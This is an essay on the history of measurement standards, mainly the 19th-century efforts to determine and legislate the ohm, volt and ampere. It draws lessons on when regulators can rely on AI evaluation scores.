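# How long measurement infrastructure took for electricity, ionizing radiation and nanomaterials, and what that suggests for AI evaluation

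## What a measurement needs before a regulator can rely on it

Measurement infrastructure is the collection of units, instruments, test methods and laboratories that lets people in different places measure the same thing and get nearly the same number. Drivers depend on it when they buy petrol, and hospitals depend on it when they prescribe a dose of radiation. Regulators depend on it too, because a legal limit on lead in drinking water works only if the inspector's laboratory and the water company's would get about the same result from the same sample.

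An AI evaluation tests what an AI system can do or tends to do, for instance whether it can break into a computer network. Developers already publish scores from such tests, but using a score in law is harder. When could a regulator lawfully block or permit an AI system based on a test score, and do earlier fields show how long it takes to reach that point? Three fields offer evidence: electrical units, from the 1840s to 1948; ionizing radiation, from the discovery of X-rays in 1895; and manufactured nanomaterials, whose particles are measured in billionths of a metre, from 2004.

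The word "lawfully" is the difficulty, because a developer barred from selling its system can challenge the decision in court with results from its own laboratory. If that laboratory runs the same test on the same system and gets a passing score, the regulator has to show why its own failing score is reliable before it can defend the decision.

AI researchers have begun to look to older fields. *Toward an evaluation science for generative AI systems* (Weidinger, Raji and colleagues, 2025) draws on the history of thermometers, car safety and drug regulation to argue that AI tests should track real-world performance, that testers should keep refining them, and that the work needs institutions. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US federal measurement laboratory, houses a Center for AI Standards and Innovation. In *Accelerating AI Innovation Through Measurement Science*,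 written for that center, Keller, Steed and Bergman appeal to NIST's long tradition in metrology, the science of measurement, and list open questions about AI measurement. The National Physical Laboratory makes a similar case for Britain in *The role of national metrology institutes in artificial intelligence and machine learning*, though it admits that the rigour of metrology can make rapid development difficult.

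### An electricity meter and a bill

The vocabulary is easiest to learn from something ordinary, such as a household's electricity bill.

The bill charges for energy, which is the *quantity* the meter measures. The official vocabulary of metrology, maintained by a joint committee of international bodies (JCGM 2012), defines a quantity as a property whose size can be expressed as a number together with a reference. On the bill, the reference is a *unit*, the kilowatt-hour, an agreed amount of energy equal to what a one-kilowatt heater uses in an hour. The reference can also be a procedure. One of the committee's examples is the Rockwell C hardness of a piece of steel, which is measured by pressing a specified point into the metal in a specified way. A reader who does not know the procedure cannot interpret the number.

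A meter can't be compared directly with the definition of a unit, so somebody has to make an object, instrument or procedure that embodies the unit, called a *standard*. Confusingly, the word also means a written specification, such as the international one for managing food safety. *Metrology in Short* (Morley and Trumpfheller, 2024), a handbook from the European association of national metrology institutes, calls the first kind measurement standards and the second documentary standards. A technician tests a household meter against a working standard, which a calibration laboratory has checked against a better one. The chain continues up to the national standard, which a single institute in each country keeps. Each step adds some uncertainty, so the test of the household meter can be no more exact than the comparisons above it.

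A *test method* specifies the voltage, currents and temperatures at which to run the meter, and how to calculate its error. Two competent technicians with equally good standards can find different errors in the same meter if one runs it at a very small current and the other at full load.

A *reference material* is a uniform, stable sample with a stated value that a laboratory can use to check its own analysis. The meter doesn't need one, but a coal-burning power station might if the law limits the sulphur in its coal. The station's laboratory can buy a jar of powdered coal with a stated sulphur content and check that its own analysis gives the same figure. Morley and Trumpfheller explain that people use such samples when the thing to measure is in a complicated mixture, like a trace element in soil or dioxins in fish. The better ones come with a certificate that gives the value, its uncertainty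 and the chain of comparisons behind it.

In an *interlaboratory comparison*, several laboratories measure the same thing and compare their results. For example, an organiser could send one meter to five laboratories in turn and ask each to measure the meter's error. National institutes compare their own standards in this way and publish the results in an open database.

The next requirement is a *binding rule*, a legal duty that an authority can enforce, unlike advice or a voluntary standard. Official-looking advice can be mistaken for a binding rule. The International Organization of Legal Metrology, a treaty body dating from 1955, had 105 active recommendations for measuring instruments in April 2024, by Morley and Trumpfheller's count, but it enforces none of them. Member states have a moral obligation to adopt the recommendations, and manufacturers are legally required to follow them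 only after a state has adopted them.

Britain's accuracy limits for electricity meters are legally binding. A meter counts as accurate if it reads no more than 2.5 per cent above the correct figure and no more than 3.5 per cent below it, according to AskCPAG's welfare-rights guide *Accuracy of the meter*. For a household that used 3,000 kilowatt-hours, any reading from 2,895 to 3,075 is acceptable. At an assumed price of 25 pence per kilowatt-hour, the bill could be anywhere from about £724 to £769. A customer who distrusts the meter can ask for an independent test. *Electricity meter accuracy and disputes*, from the Office for Product Safety and Standards, explains that the resulting determination states how far a faulty meter lies outside the legal limits, and that the supplier may then have to compensate the customer for over-billing or agree a payment plan for under-billing. A regulator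 who blocked an AI system because of its score would also be relying on a test result to justify a penalty, with much more at stake.

### Precision, agreement between laboratories, and validity

People who call a measurement reliable may mean that repeated results agree, which is called precision. A laboratory that tests one meter ten times and finds errors between 1.4 and 1.6 per cent has a precise method, and it can demonstrate this using only its own equipment.

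Suppose a second laboratory tests the same meter ten times and finds errors between 3.4 and 3.6 per cent. Its results are just as precise as the first laboratory's. But the legal limit is 2.5 per cent, so the outcome of the customer's dispute would depend on which laboratory tested the meter. The laboratories could discover the problem only by comparing their results. Metrologists use "repeatability" for agreement under the same conditions and "reproducibility" for agreement when conditions such as the operator, instrument or laboratory change. Their official vocabulary uses "precision" to cover both, which can confuse outsiders.

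A measurement must also be valid, meaning that it measures what the decision is about. Laboratories can agree with one another on a result that is not valid, and electricity meters are an unusually clear example. In 2017 the University of Twente reported that some electronic meters could read up to 582 per cent above actual consumption, so that 100 kilowatt-hours of use could appear as 682. Frank Leferink, a professor there, estimated that at least 750,000 Dutch households had potentially inaccurate meters. The 582 per cent is a worst case, and a potentially inaccurate meter may never go wrong in a given home. But according to EURAMET's *Electromagnetic Interference on Static Electricity Meters*, the page of a European research project that followed up the problem, every meter with errors of hundreds of per cent had passed inspection under the European Union's Measuring Instruments Directive.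 Any number of laboratories could have repeated the inspection and agreed on the pass, because it did not expose the meters to the electrical interference that caused the errors in use.

Whether a measurement is valid depends on the decision it informs as well as on the instrument. An electricity meter accurate to a tenth of a per cent gives a valid figure for a household's bill but a poor one for its carbon emissions, which depend on how the supplier generated the power. Improving the meter would not change that. Keller and colleagues describe a similar gap in AI testing. Claims about a system's mathematical reasoning often rest on a benchmark, a fixed set of test questions, that measures how accurately the system answers maths problems. They use the term "construct validity" for whether that accuracy reflects mathematical reasoning.

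### When a measurement counts as settled

No two laboratories agree exactly, so a regulator has to know how much agreement is enough. Metrologists decide this based on how the results will be used. JCGM defines *target measurement uncertainty* as an upper limit on uncertainty, chosen according to that use. Eurachem's *Setting and using Target Uncertainty in Chemical Measurement* (2015), guidance from a European network of analytical chemists, gives examples. Checking that a gold alloy contains the specified amount of gold requires low uncertainty because gold is expensive. For a blood glucose test, the uncertainty must be low enough to distinguish a patient's abnormal level from that of healthy people, and for a meteorite, low enough to distinguish its composition from that of other minerals.

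European law grades instruments on the same principle. It sorts shop and laboratory scales into four classes, from special accuracy, typically for precious stones and metals, to ordinary accuracy, for approximate weighing. Electricity meters come in three classes. Between 5 and 30 °C, a single-phase meter may err by up to 3.5 per cent in class A and 2 per cent in class B. Member states must accept any class A meter in homes and any class B meter in shops and light industry.

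A measurement is *settled* when independent laboratories agree within the tolerance that its use requires, so the same measurement can be settled for one purpose and unsettled for another. If laboratories typically differ by half a percentage point when measuring a meter's error, they agree closely enough for British household meters, where the permitted band is six points wide, but not for a rule that fines suppliers for every error above 0.2 per cent. A legislature can therefore unsettle a measurement by tightening a limit, even if the laboratories agree as closely as before.

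Disagreement between laboratories also matters most when a result is close to the limit. Laboratories that differ by two percentage points cannot give a firm ruling on a meter that runs 3 per cent fast, but all of them would condemn one that runs 582 per cent fast. An unsettled measurement can therefore support a regulator's decisions about extreme cases, but it leaves decisions about borderline cases open to challenge, and companies are most likely to contest those. A settled measurement is one on which laboratories agree, and it may still be invalid.

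### Six milestones for timing a field

Comparing how long different fields took requires dating the same events in each. Six events cover the path from the first complaints to a number with legal force, and one step beyond it.

| Milestone | Event that fixes the date | Why it matters |
|---|---|---|
| Recognised need | Practitioners or officials state publicly that incompatible or missing measurements are causing trouble | It starts the clock |
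| Agreed unit or definition | A body with international standing adopts a unit, or defines the thing to measure | Without it, laboratories cannot tell a real disagreement from a difference in wording |
| Agreement between laboratories | Independent laboratories compare results and differ by less than the use allows | From here on the measurement is settled for that use |
| Standing custodian | A permanent institution takes charge of the standards and the comparisons | Standards change with age and handling, and somebody has to keep checking them |
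| First binding rule | An enforceable legal duty turns on the measured number | The result can now cost somebody money or keep a product off the market |
| Revision of the quantity | The field changes which property it measures | Limits written in terms of the old property may need rewriting |

These events can happen in a different order from the one in the table. A legislature can write a limit before laboratories agree on how to check it, and a field can acquire a permanent institution long before or long after it needs one. Some of the dates are also less certain than others. Statutes and the founding of laboratories are documented, but the date of the recognised need is the least certain of the six, because a patient historian can usually find an earlier complaint. Moving that date back by ten years adds ten years to every interval counted from it.

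Morley and Trumpfheller give a reason to take the custodian seriously. Until 2019, the kilogram was defined as the mass of one particular metal object. If someone had knocked a 10-gram piece off it, the remaining 990 grams would still have been exactly one kilogram by definition, and every other weight in the world would have been wrong. A custodian guards against less noticeable damage of the same kind, such as contamination and wear from cleaning.

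Regulators can revise a quantity even when the earlier measurements of it were good. Weidinger and colleagues give the example of "crashworthiness", a car design's capacity to protect people in a collision. European regulators later widened the definition to include pedestrians and cyclists. Cars that had done well under the older definition were still just as safe for their passengers.

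## Measuring the ohm: why careful laboratories disagreed by several per cent

Electrical resistance is the extent to which a wire hinders a current. With the same battery, a wire of twice the resistance carries half the current. Measuring resistance helped telegraph companies find faults in long undersea cables, which sometimes broke or lost their insulation where nobody could inspect them. An engineer who knew the cable's resistance per kilometre could measure the resistance from the shore to the fault and work out the distance.

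Suppose a cable has a resistance of 2 units per kilometre, and an engineer on shore measures 900 units between the shore and a fault. The fault is 450 kilometres out. If the engineer's instrument uses a unit 4 per cent larger than the one in the cable's specification, it will read about 865 instead, and the repair ship will start looking some 17 kilometres from the fault.

Jayson (2015), in *The Daniell Cell, Ohm's Law and the Emergence of the International System*, recounts that each telegraph company used a length of wire of a given gauge as its own resistance standard, and that the industry had no common standard through the 1850s. In 1881, countries were still using fifteen different units of resistance. Wire was also a poor standard because its resistance depends on the metal's purity and temperature. Copper's resistance rises by about 4 per cent when it warms by 10 °C.

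### Resistance as a speed

Around 1860, the German engineer Werner Siemens introduced a unit of resistance that anyone could reproduce. It was the resistance of a column of mercury one metre long and one square millimetre in cross-section, at the temperature of melting ice. Mercury is easy to purify and, unlike a solid wire, has no history of drawing or bending that could affect its resistance. A laboratory needed only a good glass tube and a way of measuring its bore. Even so, the early Siemens units seemed to differ among themselves by one or two per cent, according to the American physicist Henry Rowland's *Research on the Absolute Unit of Electrical Resistance*.

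In 1832 Carl Friedrich Gauss measured the earth's magnetism in terms of millimetres, milligrams and seconds. His colleague at Göttingen, the physicist Wilhelm Weber, published measurements of resistance on the same principle in 1851. In an *absolute determination* like Weber's, the experimenter finds an electrical quantity from length, mass and time, without comparing it with another electrical object.

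In Weber's system, resistance has the units of speed. A thought experiment shows why. Two parallel rails lie one metre apart in a vertical magnetic field of unit strength, and a metal bar slides along them. The moving bar generates a voltage that, in these units, equals its speed. If the wire under test connects the rails, and the resistance of the rails and bar is negligible, the current equals the voltage divided by the wire's resistance. The resistance is therefore numerically equal to the speed at which the bar produces one unit of current. The unit of current is defined by the magnetic force that a current exerts, so the measurement needs no reference wire.

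One metre per second is too small a resistance to be a practical unit for telegraph lines, so the ohm was to be ten million metres per second. The metre's inventors had intended the distance from the pole to the equator to be ten million metres, so physicists wrote the ohm as one "earth quadrant per second".

The advantage of the absolute unit is that it connects electricity to energy. The square of a current multiplied by a resistance, both in absolute units, equals the rate at which the wire gives off heat, in the units engineers use for mechanical work. With Siemens's mercury unit, the same calculation needs a conversion factor, and finding that factor takes an absolute determination. The disadvantage of Weber's system is that it takes a difficult experiment to find out which piece of wire has a resistance of one ohm.

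### The spinning coil

In 1861 two telegraph engineers, Latimer Clark and Charles Bright, urged the British Association for the Advancement of Science to establish a full system of electrical units. The physicist William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, took the lead in forming a committee, which chose the absolute system. James Clerk Maxwell, Balfour Stewart and Fleeming Jenkin began the measurements at King's College London in 1863, and Maxwell and Jenkin repeated them the next year with Charles Hockin.

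They used Thomson's method. They wound insulated copper wire into a circular coil, joined its ends, and spun it about a vertical axis. The earth's magnetic field induced a current in the coil as it turned. At the centre of the coil, a small magnet hung on a silk fibre and normally pointed north. The current turned it away from north, and the experimenters measured the angle. A coil of lower resistance carries more current and deflects the magnet further.

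Let *n* be the number of turns in the coil, *a* their average radius, *N* the number of revolutions the coil makes per second, *R* its resistance, *H* the horizontal strength of the earth's field, and *θ* the angle through which the magnet turns.

The turns together enclose an area of nπa², and the coil rotates through an angle of 2πN every second. The induced voltage is greatest when the plane of the coil lies north and south, and its value at that moment is

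nπa² × 2πN × H.

Dividing by R gives the greatest current. A current in the coil produces a magnetic field at the centre equal to the current multiplied by 2πn/a. This field points along the coil's axis, so it swings round as the coil turns. The current reverses every half-turn, however, and the result is that the east–west part of the field always pushes the magnet in the same direction, while the north–south part cancels over a full turn. Averaged over a turn, the east–west part is half its greatest value:

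½ × (2πn/a) × (nπa² × 2πN × H) / R = 2π³n²NaH / R.

The magnet settles between this sideways field and the earth's field, H. The tangent of its angle is the ratio of the two, and H drops out:

tan θ = 2π³n²Na / R, or **R = 2π³n²Na cot θ**.

Everything on the right except N and a is a pure number. A length multiplied by a number of turns per second is a speed, as Weber's system requires. The method was attractive because H cancels, so the result does not depend on the strength of the earth's field, which varies from place to place and from hour to hour.

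The Committee's coil had 313 turns with an average radius of about 15.8 centimetres. If its resistance is 4.6 ohms and it rotates four times a second, the formula gives a deflection of just under 5 degrees. A one per cent change in the resistance would move the magnet by about a twentieth of a degree.

This formula needed several corrections for the real experiment. The coil's windings had some width and depth, and were split into two halves with a gap between them for the fibre. The fibre resisted twisting, and the magnet induced a small extra current. By far the largest correction was for *self-induction*. A changing current creates a changing magnetic field, which opposes the change, so the current in the coil was weaker than the simple formula implies and peaked late. Rayleigh (1900), in *Scientific Papers*, puts the delay at 20 degrees of rotation at the Committee's higher speeds, and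 the correction to the resistance at about 8 per cent.

Spinning the coil clockwise and anticlockwise should have given the same resistance, but in two of the experiments the results differed by more than 7 per cent. Averaging the two directions removed most of this difference, and the overall results for 1863 and 1864 differed by only 0.16 per cent. The final figure had a *probable error* of about 0.1 per cent, meaning that the true value had an even chance of lying within that margin if scatter was the only source of error. By 1865 the Committee had made standard resistors and sent them to scientists and to directors of public telegraphs in several countries. Physicists called the resistance of these standards the B.A. unit, which was meant to equal one ohm.

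### A disagreement of four per cent

The Committee's ohm was about 1.3 per cent too small, although nobody could have known this from the scatter in the Committee's measurements. The first sign of a problem was that other people's measurements disagreed with it in both directions.

Friedrich Kohlrausch, working in Germany, published a measurement of the ohm in 1870. He used an earth inductor, a coil flipped over in the earth's magnetic field to produce a pulse of current, and combined it with observations of how quickly a swinging magnet came to rest near a closed circuit. His result put the B.A. unit at 1.0196 ohms, nearly 2 per cent too large.

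In Copenhagen in 1873, Ludvig Lorenz spun a metal disc inside a coil and measured the voltage between its centre and its edge. He expressed his result in terms of mercury, so comparing it with the Committee's required the ratio of the mercury-based Siemens unit to the B.A. unit. Rowland had two values for that ratio, 0.962 and 0.953. With the first, Lorenz's result put the B.A. unit at 0.970 ohms, and with the second, at 0.980. Physicists disagreed about the ratio by 1 per cent, even though finding it required only a comparison of two resistances and no absolute measurement.

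The higher of Lorenz's figures differed from Kohlrausch's by four per cent, with the Committee's in the middle. Rowland, professor of physics at Johns Hopkins University, thought this very strange for experiments that ought to have been exact. He decided to measure the ohm himself by a new method, and he also went through the earlier work looking for the faults.

Rowland was hardest on Kohlrausch, whose result depended on the square of the area of the earth inductor, and therefore on the fourth power of its radius. The inductor was an old one of Weber's, wound in many layers of wire more than 3 millimetres thick, so it was hard to say where to measure the radius from. An error of half a millimetre in the radius would change the result by 1.4 per cent. Rowland also pointed out that Weber had used the same inductor in 1862, and that no other apparatus had ever made the B.A. unit too large.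 Rayleigh later suspected the levelling, which Kohlrausch's paper did not discuss. If the inductor's axis had leaned about a third of a degree from the vertical, that alone would account for 3 per cent.

Rowland discussed Lorenz's work more briefly, since Lorenz had mainly wanted to demonstrate a method. Rowland objected that the disc was too large for the coil around it.

In the Committee's experiment, he noticed that the resistance seemed to depend on how fast the coil was turning, which it should not. He assumed that an unknown disturbance grew with the square of the speed, and calculated that the Committee would have found 0.9926 ohms at zero speed. He thought the spinning coil set up currents in the heavy metal frame around it, but his calculation did not depend on that explanation. It implied that the Committee's own data did not support its answer.

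Rowland's new method used two coils placed end to end, with no spinning parts. He passed a current through one coil and suddenly reversed it. This sent a pulse of current through the other coil, which kicked the needle of a galvanometer (an instrument that shows current by the movement of a magnet). He could calculate the resistance of the second circuit from the size of the kick and the dimensions of the coils. He used three coils in pairs, with each pair in four positions, so that an error in measuring one coil would make the results disagree.

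Rowland found the B.A. unit too small by about 0.88 per cent. He calls it "too great" by that amount in the opening remarks of his article, but this is evidently a slip. His table gives the unit's value as 0.9912 ohms, and his discussion of the Committee's experiments describes it as smaller than intended. His final figure, in *The Physical Papers of Henry Augustus Rowland*, is 0.9911 earth quadrants per second. Rayleigh also read him as finding the unit nearly 1 per cent too small.

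Rowland estimated the probable error of his absolute measurement at 0.04 per cent, but he still had to convert the result into B.A. units using standard coils bought from London instrument makers. Two nominally 10-ohm coils differed by 0.17 per cent. His value for the B.A. unit ranged from 0.9896 to 0.9926 ohms, depending on which maker's coils he trusted.

### Rayleigh repeats the experiment

Lord Rayleigh became professor of physics at Cambridge in 1879. The Committee's original apparatus was in his laboratory, in poor repair, and nobody had used the method since the Committee. In 1880 he set out to repeat the measurement using the apparatus, with the physicist Arthur Schuster and with Eleanor Sidgwick, his sister-in-law, who took many of the readings.

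The Committee had turned the coil by hand, through gearing, and timed it with a bell that rang every hundred revolutions. Rayleigh's group drove it with a jet of water from a cistern at the top of the building, and judged its speed by looking at a toothed pattern on the coil's axis through slits on a vibrating tuning fork. At the right speed the teeth appeared to stand still. The Committee had relied on photographic records from Kew to allow for changes in the earth's field, and passing steamers had disturbed the magnet in its own apparatus. Rayleigh's group put a second magnet in the same room, far enough from the coil to be unaffected by it, and read both magnets at once.

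The deflections at high speed were too small. Rayleigh and his colleagues looked for a mechanical cause, and even unwound the wire to search for a bad contact. After what Rayleigh called "much vexation and delay", they found that the Committee's printed report understated the effect of self-induction by a factor of nearly ten.

This error appeared only in the report. The Committee's calculations had used a much better figure, but it was also wrong. In Weber's system self-induction is a length, and the Committee had taken it to be 437,440 metres for this coil. Rayleigh's group estimated it from the deflections at different speeds, from a separate electrical measurement, and by calculation from the coil's dimensions. All three methods gave about 451,000 metres.

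The 3 per cent difference in self-induction made the correction about 8 per cent too small, because self-induction enters the correction partly as a square. At the highest speeds, the correction should have reduced the resistance by some 8 per cent, so the Committee overestimated its coil's resistance by about 0.6 per cent. As a result, the standards it issued were too small.

Self-induction explains only part of the error. Rayleigh accepted Rowland's 0.9926 as the value that the original experiments really supported, which accounts for a little over half of the discrepancy. He also found that the Committee's constant for the size and shape of the coil did not match its published dimensions. Maxwell had interchanged the width and depth of the winding in one of his papers, and making the same swap in the calculation gives a constant close to the one the Committee used. Correcting the constant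 would lower the value to 0.9910. Rayleigh offered this explanation "with all reserve", because after seventeen years it was impossible to check. The remaining 0.4 or 0.5 per cent has no known explanation.

None of this could have appeared in the Committee's probable error, which measured how far its runs scattered around their average. Every run used the same coil and the same value for self-induction, so a mistake in either moved all the results in the same direction. More runs would have reduced the probable error without making the B.A. unit more accurate. Only the speed of rotation varied in a useful way, which let Rowland find a problem in the data fourteen years later.

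The old apparatus gave Rayleigh and Schuster a value of 0.9893 ohms. Schuster calculated a one-in-ten chance that this was wrong by one part in a thousand or more, leaving aside systematic errors. They then ordered a new coil one and a half times as large, and the result changed by nearly three parts in a thousand. Rayleigh suspected an error in the measurement of the old coil. Its wire was unevenly wound, and measuring around an uneven winding with a tape tends to overestimate the average radius.

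The new apparatus had its own problems. Currents appeared in the metal ring that carried the wire, and the group had to measure and subtract their effect. The first series of runs was doubtful because the paper scale for reading the deflections was in three strips, and the gaps between them had widened. Rayleigh replaced it with a graduated glass tube. Rowland had suspected Kohlrausch of using a paper scale too. In the second series, one night's readings were off by up to half a millimetre, and months later the group traced this to a loose leg on a copper contact, which someone had riveted but forgotten to solder. In the third series, readings at the same speed agreed to better than one part in 3,000, and the group found the B.A. unit to be 0.9865 ohms.

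### Agreement on a length of mercury

Rayleigh's value needed support from other methods, since a single apparatus had misled people before. James Joule's earlier measurements of how much heat a given amount of work produces provided one independent check. He had measured this once by stirring water and once by passing a current through a wire of known resistance in B.A. units, and the two answers differed by 1.3 per cent. Rayleigh pointed out that they would agree if the B.A. unit were really 0.9873 ohms. Richard Glazebrook, also at Cambridge, then used a method very similar to Rowland's and got practically the same value as Rayleigh. Rayleigh had wondered whether Rowland's type of galvanometer caused his slightly higher figure, but Glazebrook's result suggested that it did not.

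The last step was a good comparison with mercury. An international congress in Paris in 1881 had decided that "ohm" should mean the absolute unit, not the Committee's coil, and had recommended stating absolute measurements in terms of mercury. Rayleigh and Sidgwick made the comparison in *On the specific resistance of mercury* (1882) and found the Siemens unit to be 0.9413 ohms. One ohm is therefore the resistance of a mercury column 106.2 centimetres long.

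The table compares the earlier results in the same way. The third column shows how far each one is from Rayleigh's 1882 value, as a percentage of an ohm.

| Determination | B.A. unit, in ohms | Distance from 0.9865 | Stated probable error | Mercury column equal to one ohm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| British Association, 1864 | 1.0000 | 1.35% | about 0.1% | 104.8 cm |
| Kohlrausch, 1870 | 1.0196 | 3.3% | 0.33% | 102.8 cm |
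| Lorenz, 1873 | 0.979 | 0.8% | none quoted | 107.1 cm |
| Rowland, 1878 | 0.9911 | 0.46% | 0.04% | 105.7 cm |
| Rayleigh and Schuster, 1881 | 0.9893 | 0.28% | about 0.04% | 105.9 cm |
| Rayleigh, 1882 | 0.9865 | – | – | 106.2 cm |

Where a probable error is available, the actual error is at least seven times as large. The experimenters were some of the best of the century. Kohlrausch tried to include constant errors in his margin, and his result was still off by ten times that margin.

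The error in the B.A. unit mattered little for locating faults in cables. If a company specified its cable in B.A. units and tested it with a copy of the same coil, it got the right distance to the fault even if the unit's assumed value in metres per second was wrong. Rayleigh and Sidgwick saw no reason for people to stop using the B.A. unit yet. The error did matter to anyone calculating energy from a current and a resistance. A spread of four per cent between laboratories is more than a British household meter may now legally over-read.

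By 1885 more than twenty people or teams had measured the ohm, using at least seven methods. Most of the remaining disagreement came from a few results. Kohlrausch's 1870 result, obtained with an earth inductor and a damped magnet, was the furthest from the others. H. Weber (not Wilhelm) had used more than one method and found the B.A. unit almost exactly right, but Rayleigh could not judge how much weight to give this result because Weber had published too few details. Lorenz's first result was also an outlier, but after comparing six methods Rayleigh concluded that Lorenz's spinning disc offered the best chance of success, because small errors in measuring the apparatus affected its result least. He and Sidgwick published their own determination using the spinning disc in 1883.

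Rowland also started again, with money from the US Congress. He had coils a metre across and planned to use at least three methods. In 1884 he wrote to the international conference on electrical units in Paris, asking it not to fix the value of the ohm until he had finished, which he expected to do in November. The conference adopted a "legal ohm" anyway, defined by a column of mercury 106 centimetres long. By the early 1890s the measurements had converged on 106.3 centimetres.

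## Electrical units in law: from the Paris congress of 1881 to the London conference of 1908

A *legal unit* is a unit that a law or official order makes compulsory for trade or enforcement. The "legal ohm" of 1884 never became one, because no government put it into law. Governments began to legislate on electrical units in 1894, when people were already buying and selling electricity for light and power. Silsbee (1949) points out in *Establishment and Maintenance of the Electrical Units* that telegraph engineers had mainly needed to measure resistance. Power stations and the factories that equipped them also needed to measure current and voltage.

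A legal unit can differ slightly from the theoretical unit it stands for. Checking a coil against the theoretical ohm requires an absolute determination, so legislators have to choose something a laboratory can make or keep, such as a column of mercury or a particular coil, and define its resistance as one ohm. If physicists later find that the column's resistance is 1.0005 theoretical ohms, a coil that matches the column is still legally correct.

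### The compromise of 1881

At the Paris congress of 1881, British scientists wanted absolute units, while German engineers wanted a practical standard like Siemens's column of mercury. *History of the electrical units* (Borvon, 2012) quotes at length an account of the bargaining by the congress's secretary, the French physicist Eleuthère Mascart. The committee on units became so confused at its second session that the chairman broke off the debate, saying it was late. A few members then met for dinner at the Hôtel Chatham, including William Thomson, Werner Siemens, and Siemens's brother William, who lived in Britain. After much hesitation, Werner Siemens accepted the absolute system, provided that the text described it as being for practical use, and Mascart wrote out the agreement at the dinner.

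Siemens accepted a change to the length of his column but kept mercury as the material. A mercury column one square millimetre in cross-section would represent the absolute ohm in practice, and an international commission was to determine its length.

When the commission's conference chose 106 centimetres in 1884, most of the best results were already close to 106.3. *Electric Units and Standards*, a 1916 circular from the Bureau of Standards (now NIST), explains that the delegates preferred a provisional figure whose last digit they could be sure of. The same uncertainty kept governments from legislating. The legal ohm came into some use anyway, and it was 0.3 per cent smaller than the unit governments eventually adopted.

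### Chicago and the laws of 1894

In December 1890 the Board of Trade, the British ministry responsible for weights and measures, set up a committee to consider what electrical standards trade needed. The Board, the Post Office, the Royal Society, the British Association and the Institution of Electrical Engineers each supplied two members. British, German, French and American experts discussed the committee's proposals at Edinburgh in 1892 and agreed on the main numbers. Delegates of ten governments adopted them at a congress in Chicago in 1893.

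| Unit | Meaning in theory | What represented it in practice |
|---|---|---|
| Ohm | 1,000,000,000 absolute (centimetre-gram-second) units | A column of mercury at 0 °C, 106.3 cm long, with a mass of 14.4521 grams |
| Ampere | One-tenth of an absolute unit | The current that deposits 0.001118 grams of silver per second |
| Volt | The voltage that drives one ampere through one ohm | The voltage of a Clark cell at 15 °C, divided by 1.434 |

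The mass of the mercury replaces the cross-section in the earlier definition. A tube 106.3 centimetres long with a bore of one square millimetre holds about 14.45 grams, and weighing the contents of a narrow tube is easier than measuring its bore. To measure a current by the second recipe, an experimenter uses a silver voltameter, passing the current through a solution of silver nitrate and weighing the silver that collects in a platinum bowl. The Clark cell is a battery with a very steady voltage and electrodes of mercury and zinc amalgam. With these three recipes, an isolated laboratory could reproduce the units.

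The US Congress legislated first, on 12 July 1894. Its Act describes the international ohm as "substantially equal" to the absolute unit, and the silver recipe as the "practical equivalent" of the absolute ampere. Congress left the detailed instructions to the National Academy of Sciences, which published them in February 1895. Canada followed within two weeks of the Act, and Britain on 23 August 1894 with an Order in Council (a government order made under an existing Act). France issued a decree in 1896, Germany passed a law in 1898, and Austria issued an ordinance in 1900. The other four governments represented at Chicago did not act on the congress's resolutions. According to NIST, no two of the six countries that acted defined the units in exactly the same way.

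The British Order approved particular instruments as the country's standards, including a coil for the ohm. It stated that they were accurate to within 0.01 per cent for the ohm and 0.1 per cent for the ampere and the volt. In 1903 the coil's resistance was about 0.016 per cent below the international ohm, outside the stated limit. A new Order, which The Gazette printed in January 1910, corrected for this by raising the temperature at which the coil counted as one ohm from 15.4 °C to 16.4 °C, since a warmer wire has a higher resistance.

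Germany's law had the clearest consequences for trade. From 1902, a supplier who used an incorrect meter to charge customers for electricity risked a fine of up to 100 marks or four weeks in prison, and the authorities could seize the meter. The American Act contains no penalties.

### Ohm's law as an experimental question

According to Ohm's law, voltage equals current multiplied by resistance, so definitions of the ohm and the ampere are enough to define the volt. The Chicago delegates also specified the volt separately, and the two methods produced different values.

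Suppose an experimenter has a coil whose resistance is exactly one ohm according to the mercury column. She passes a current through it and adjusts the current until the voltage across the coil balances that of a Clark cell at 15 °C. Her silver voltameter shows that the current is 1.4328 amperes. By Ohm's law, the cell gives

1.4328 amperes × 1 ohm = 1.4328 volts.

But by the Clark cell recipe, it gives 1.434 volts. She has made no mistake, so the only way to reconcile the figures is to put a coefficient into Ohm's law:

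voltage = 1.0008 × current × resistance.

As Silsbee explains, defining all three units independently means that the coefficient in Ohm's law has to be measured. The experimenter can also calculate the power in the same coil at the same moment in three ways, each with a different result. Squaring the current and multiplying by the resistance gives 2.0529 watts, multiplying voltage by current gives 2.0546 watts, and squaring the voltage and dividing by the resistance gives 2.0564 watts. The highest figure is 0.17 per cent above the lowest.

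Germany adopted the figure of 1.4328 because experiments in the five years after the Chicago congress suggested that 1.434 was nearly 0.1 per cent too high, according to the Bureau of Standards' *Announcement of a Change in the Value of the International Volt* (1910). The United States, Britain and France kept 1.434. In practice, all four countries took the volt from standard cells, because absolute measurements were difficult and silver voltameters gave inconsistent results. National volts therefore differed, and they changed again as laboratories improved their cells and replaced the Clark cell with the Weston cell, which uses cadmium instead of zinc and whose voltage varies much less with temperature.

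| Country and period | How much smaller its volt was than the volt of 1911 |
|---|---|
| Britain, before 1906 | 0.130% |
| Britain, 1906–1908 | 0.106% |
| United States, before 1911 | 0.084% |
| Germany, before 1911 | 0.032% |
| Britain, 1909–1910 | 0.010% |

These differences caused at least one commercial dispute. An American customer ordered precision wattmeters, which measure electrical power, from a German manufacturer. The manufacturer guaranteed their accuracy but forgot that the American volt was smaller than the German one. The customer tested the wattmeters and rejected one that fell just outside the guaranteed limits. The Bureau of Standards remarked that the instrument would have passed if the two countries had used the same volt.

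An error of this size was harmless to most buyers and sellers. British law now lets a household meter over-read by about twenty times the largest difference in the table. The Clark cell's error was also within the 0.1 per cent tolerance that the British Order set for the volt. In a 2007 article listed on PhilArchive, the historian Michael Kershaw calls the international units a major step forward, though flawed in theory and technique.

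The laws of 1894 fixed units that were good enough for trade. Phrases like "substantially equal" show that the drafters knew the units were approximate, but they were less aware that the units were inconsistent with one another. Some governments legislated before experts had recognised this inconsistency. Germany and Austria, which legislated afterwards, left the Clark cell out of their definitions of the volt.

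### London, 1908

A congress in St. Louis in 1904 officially recognised the conflicts between national laws, and a smaller conference in Berlin the next year tried to resolve them. In *Az elektromos mértékegységek fejlődése a SI rendszerben*, a lecture on the history of the electrical units, Kind (1978) recounts that the German hosts surprised their guests by proposing an international bureau for electrical measures, which would probably be housed in the hosts' own laboratory. The guests declined, but they agreed that only two units should have independent definitions and that the ohm should be one of them.

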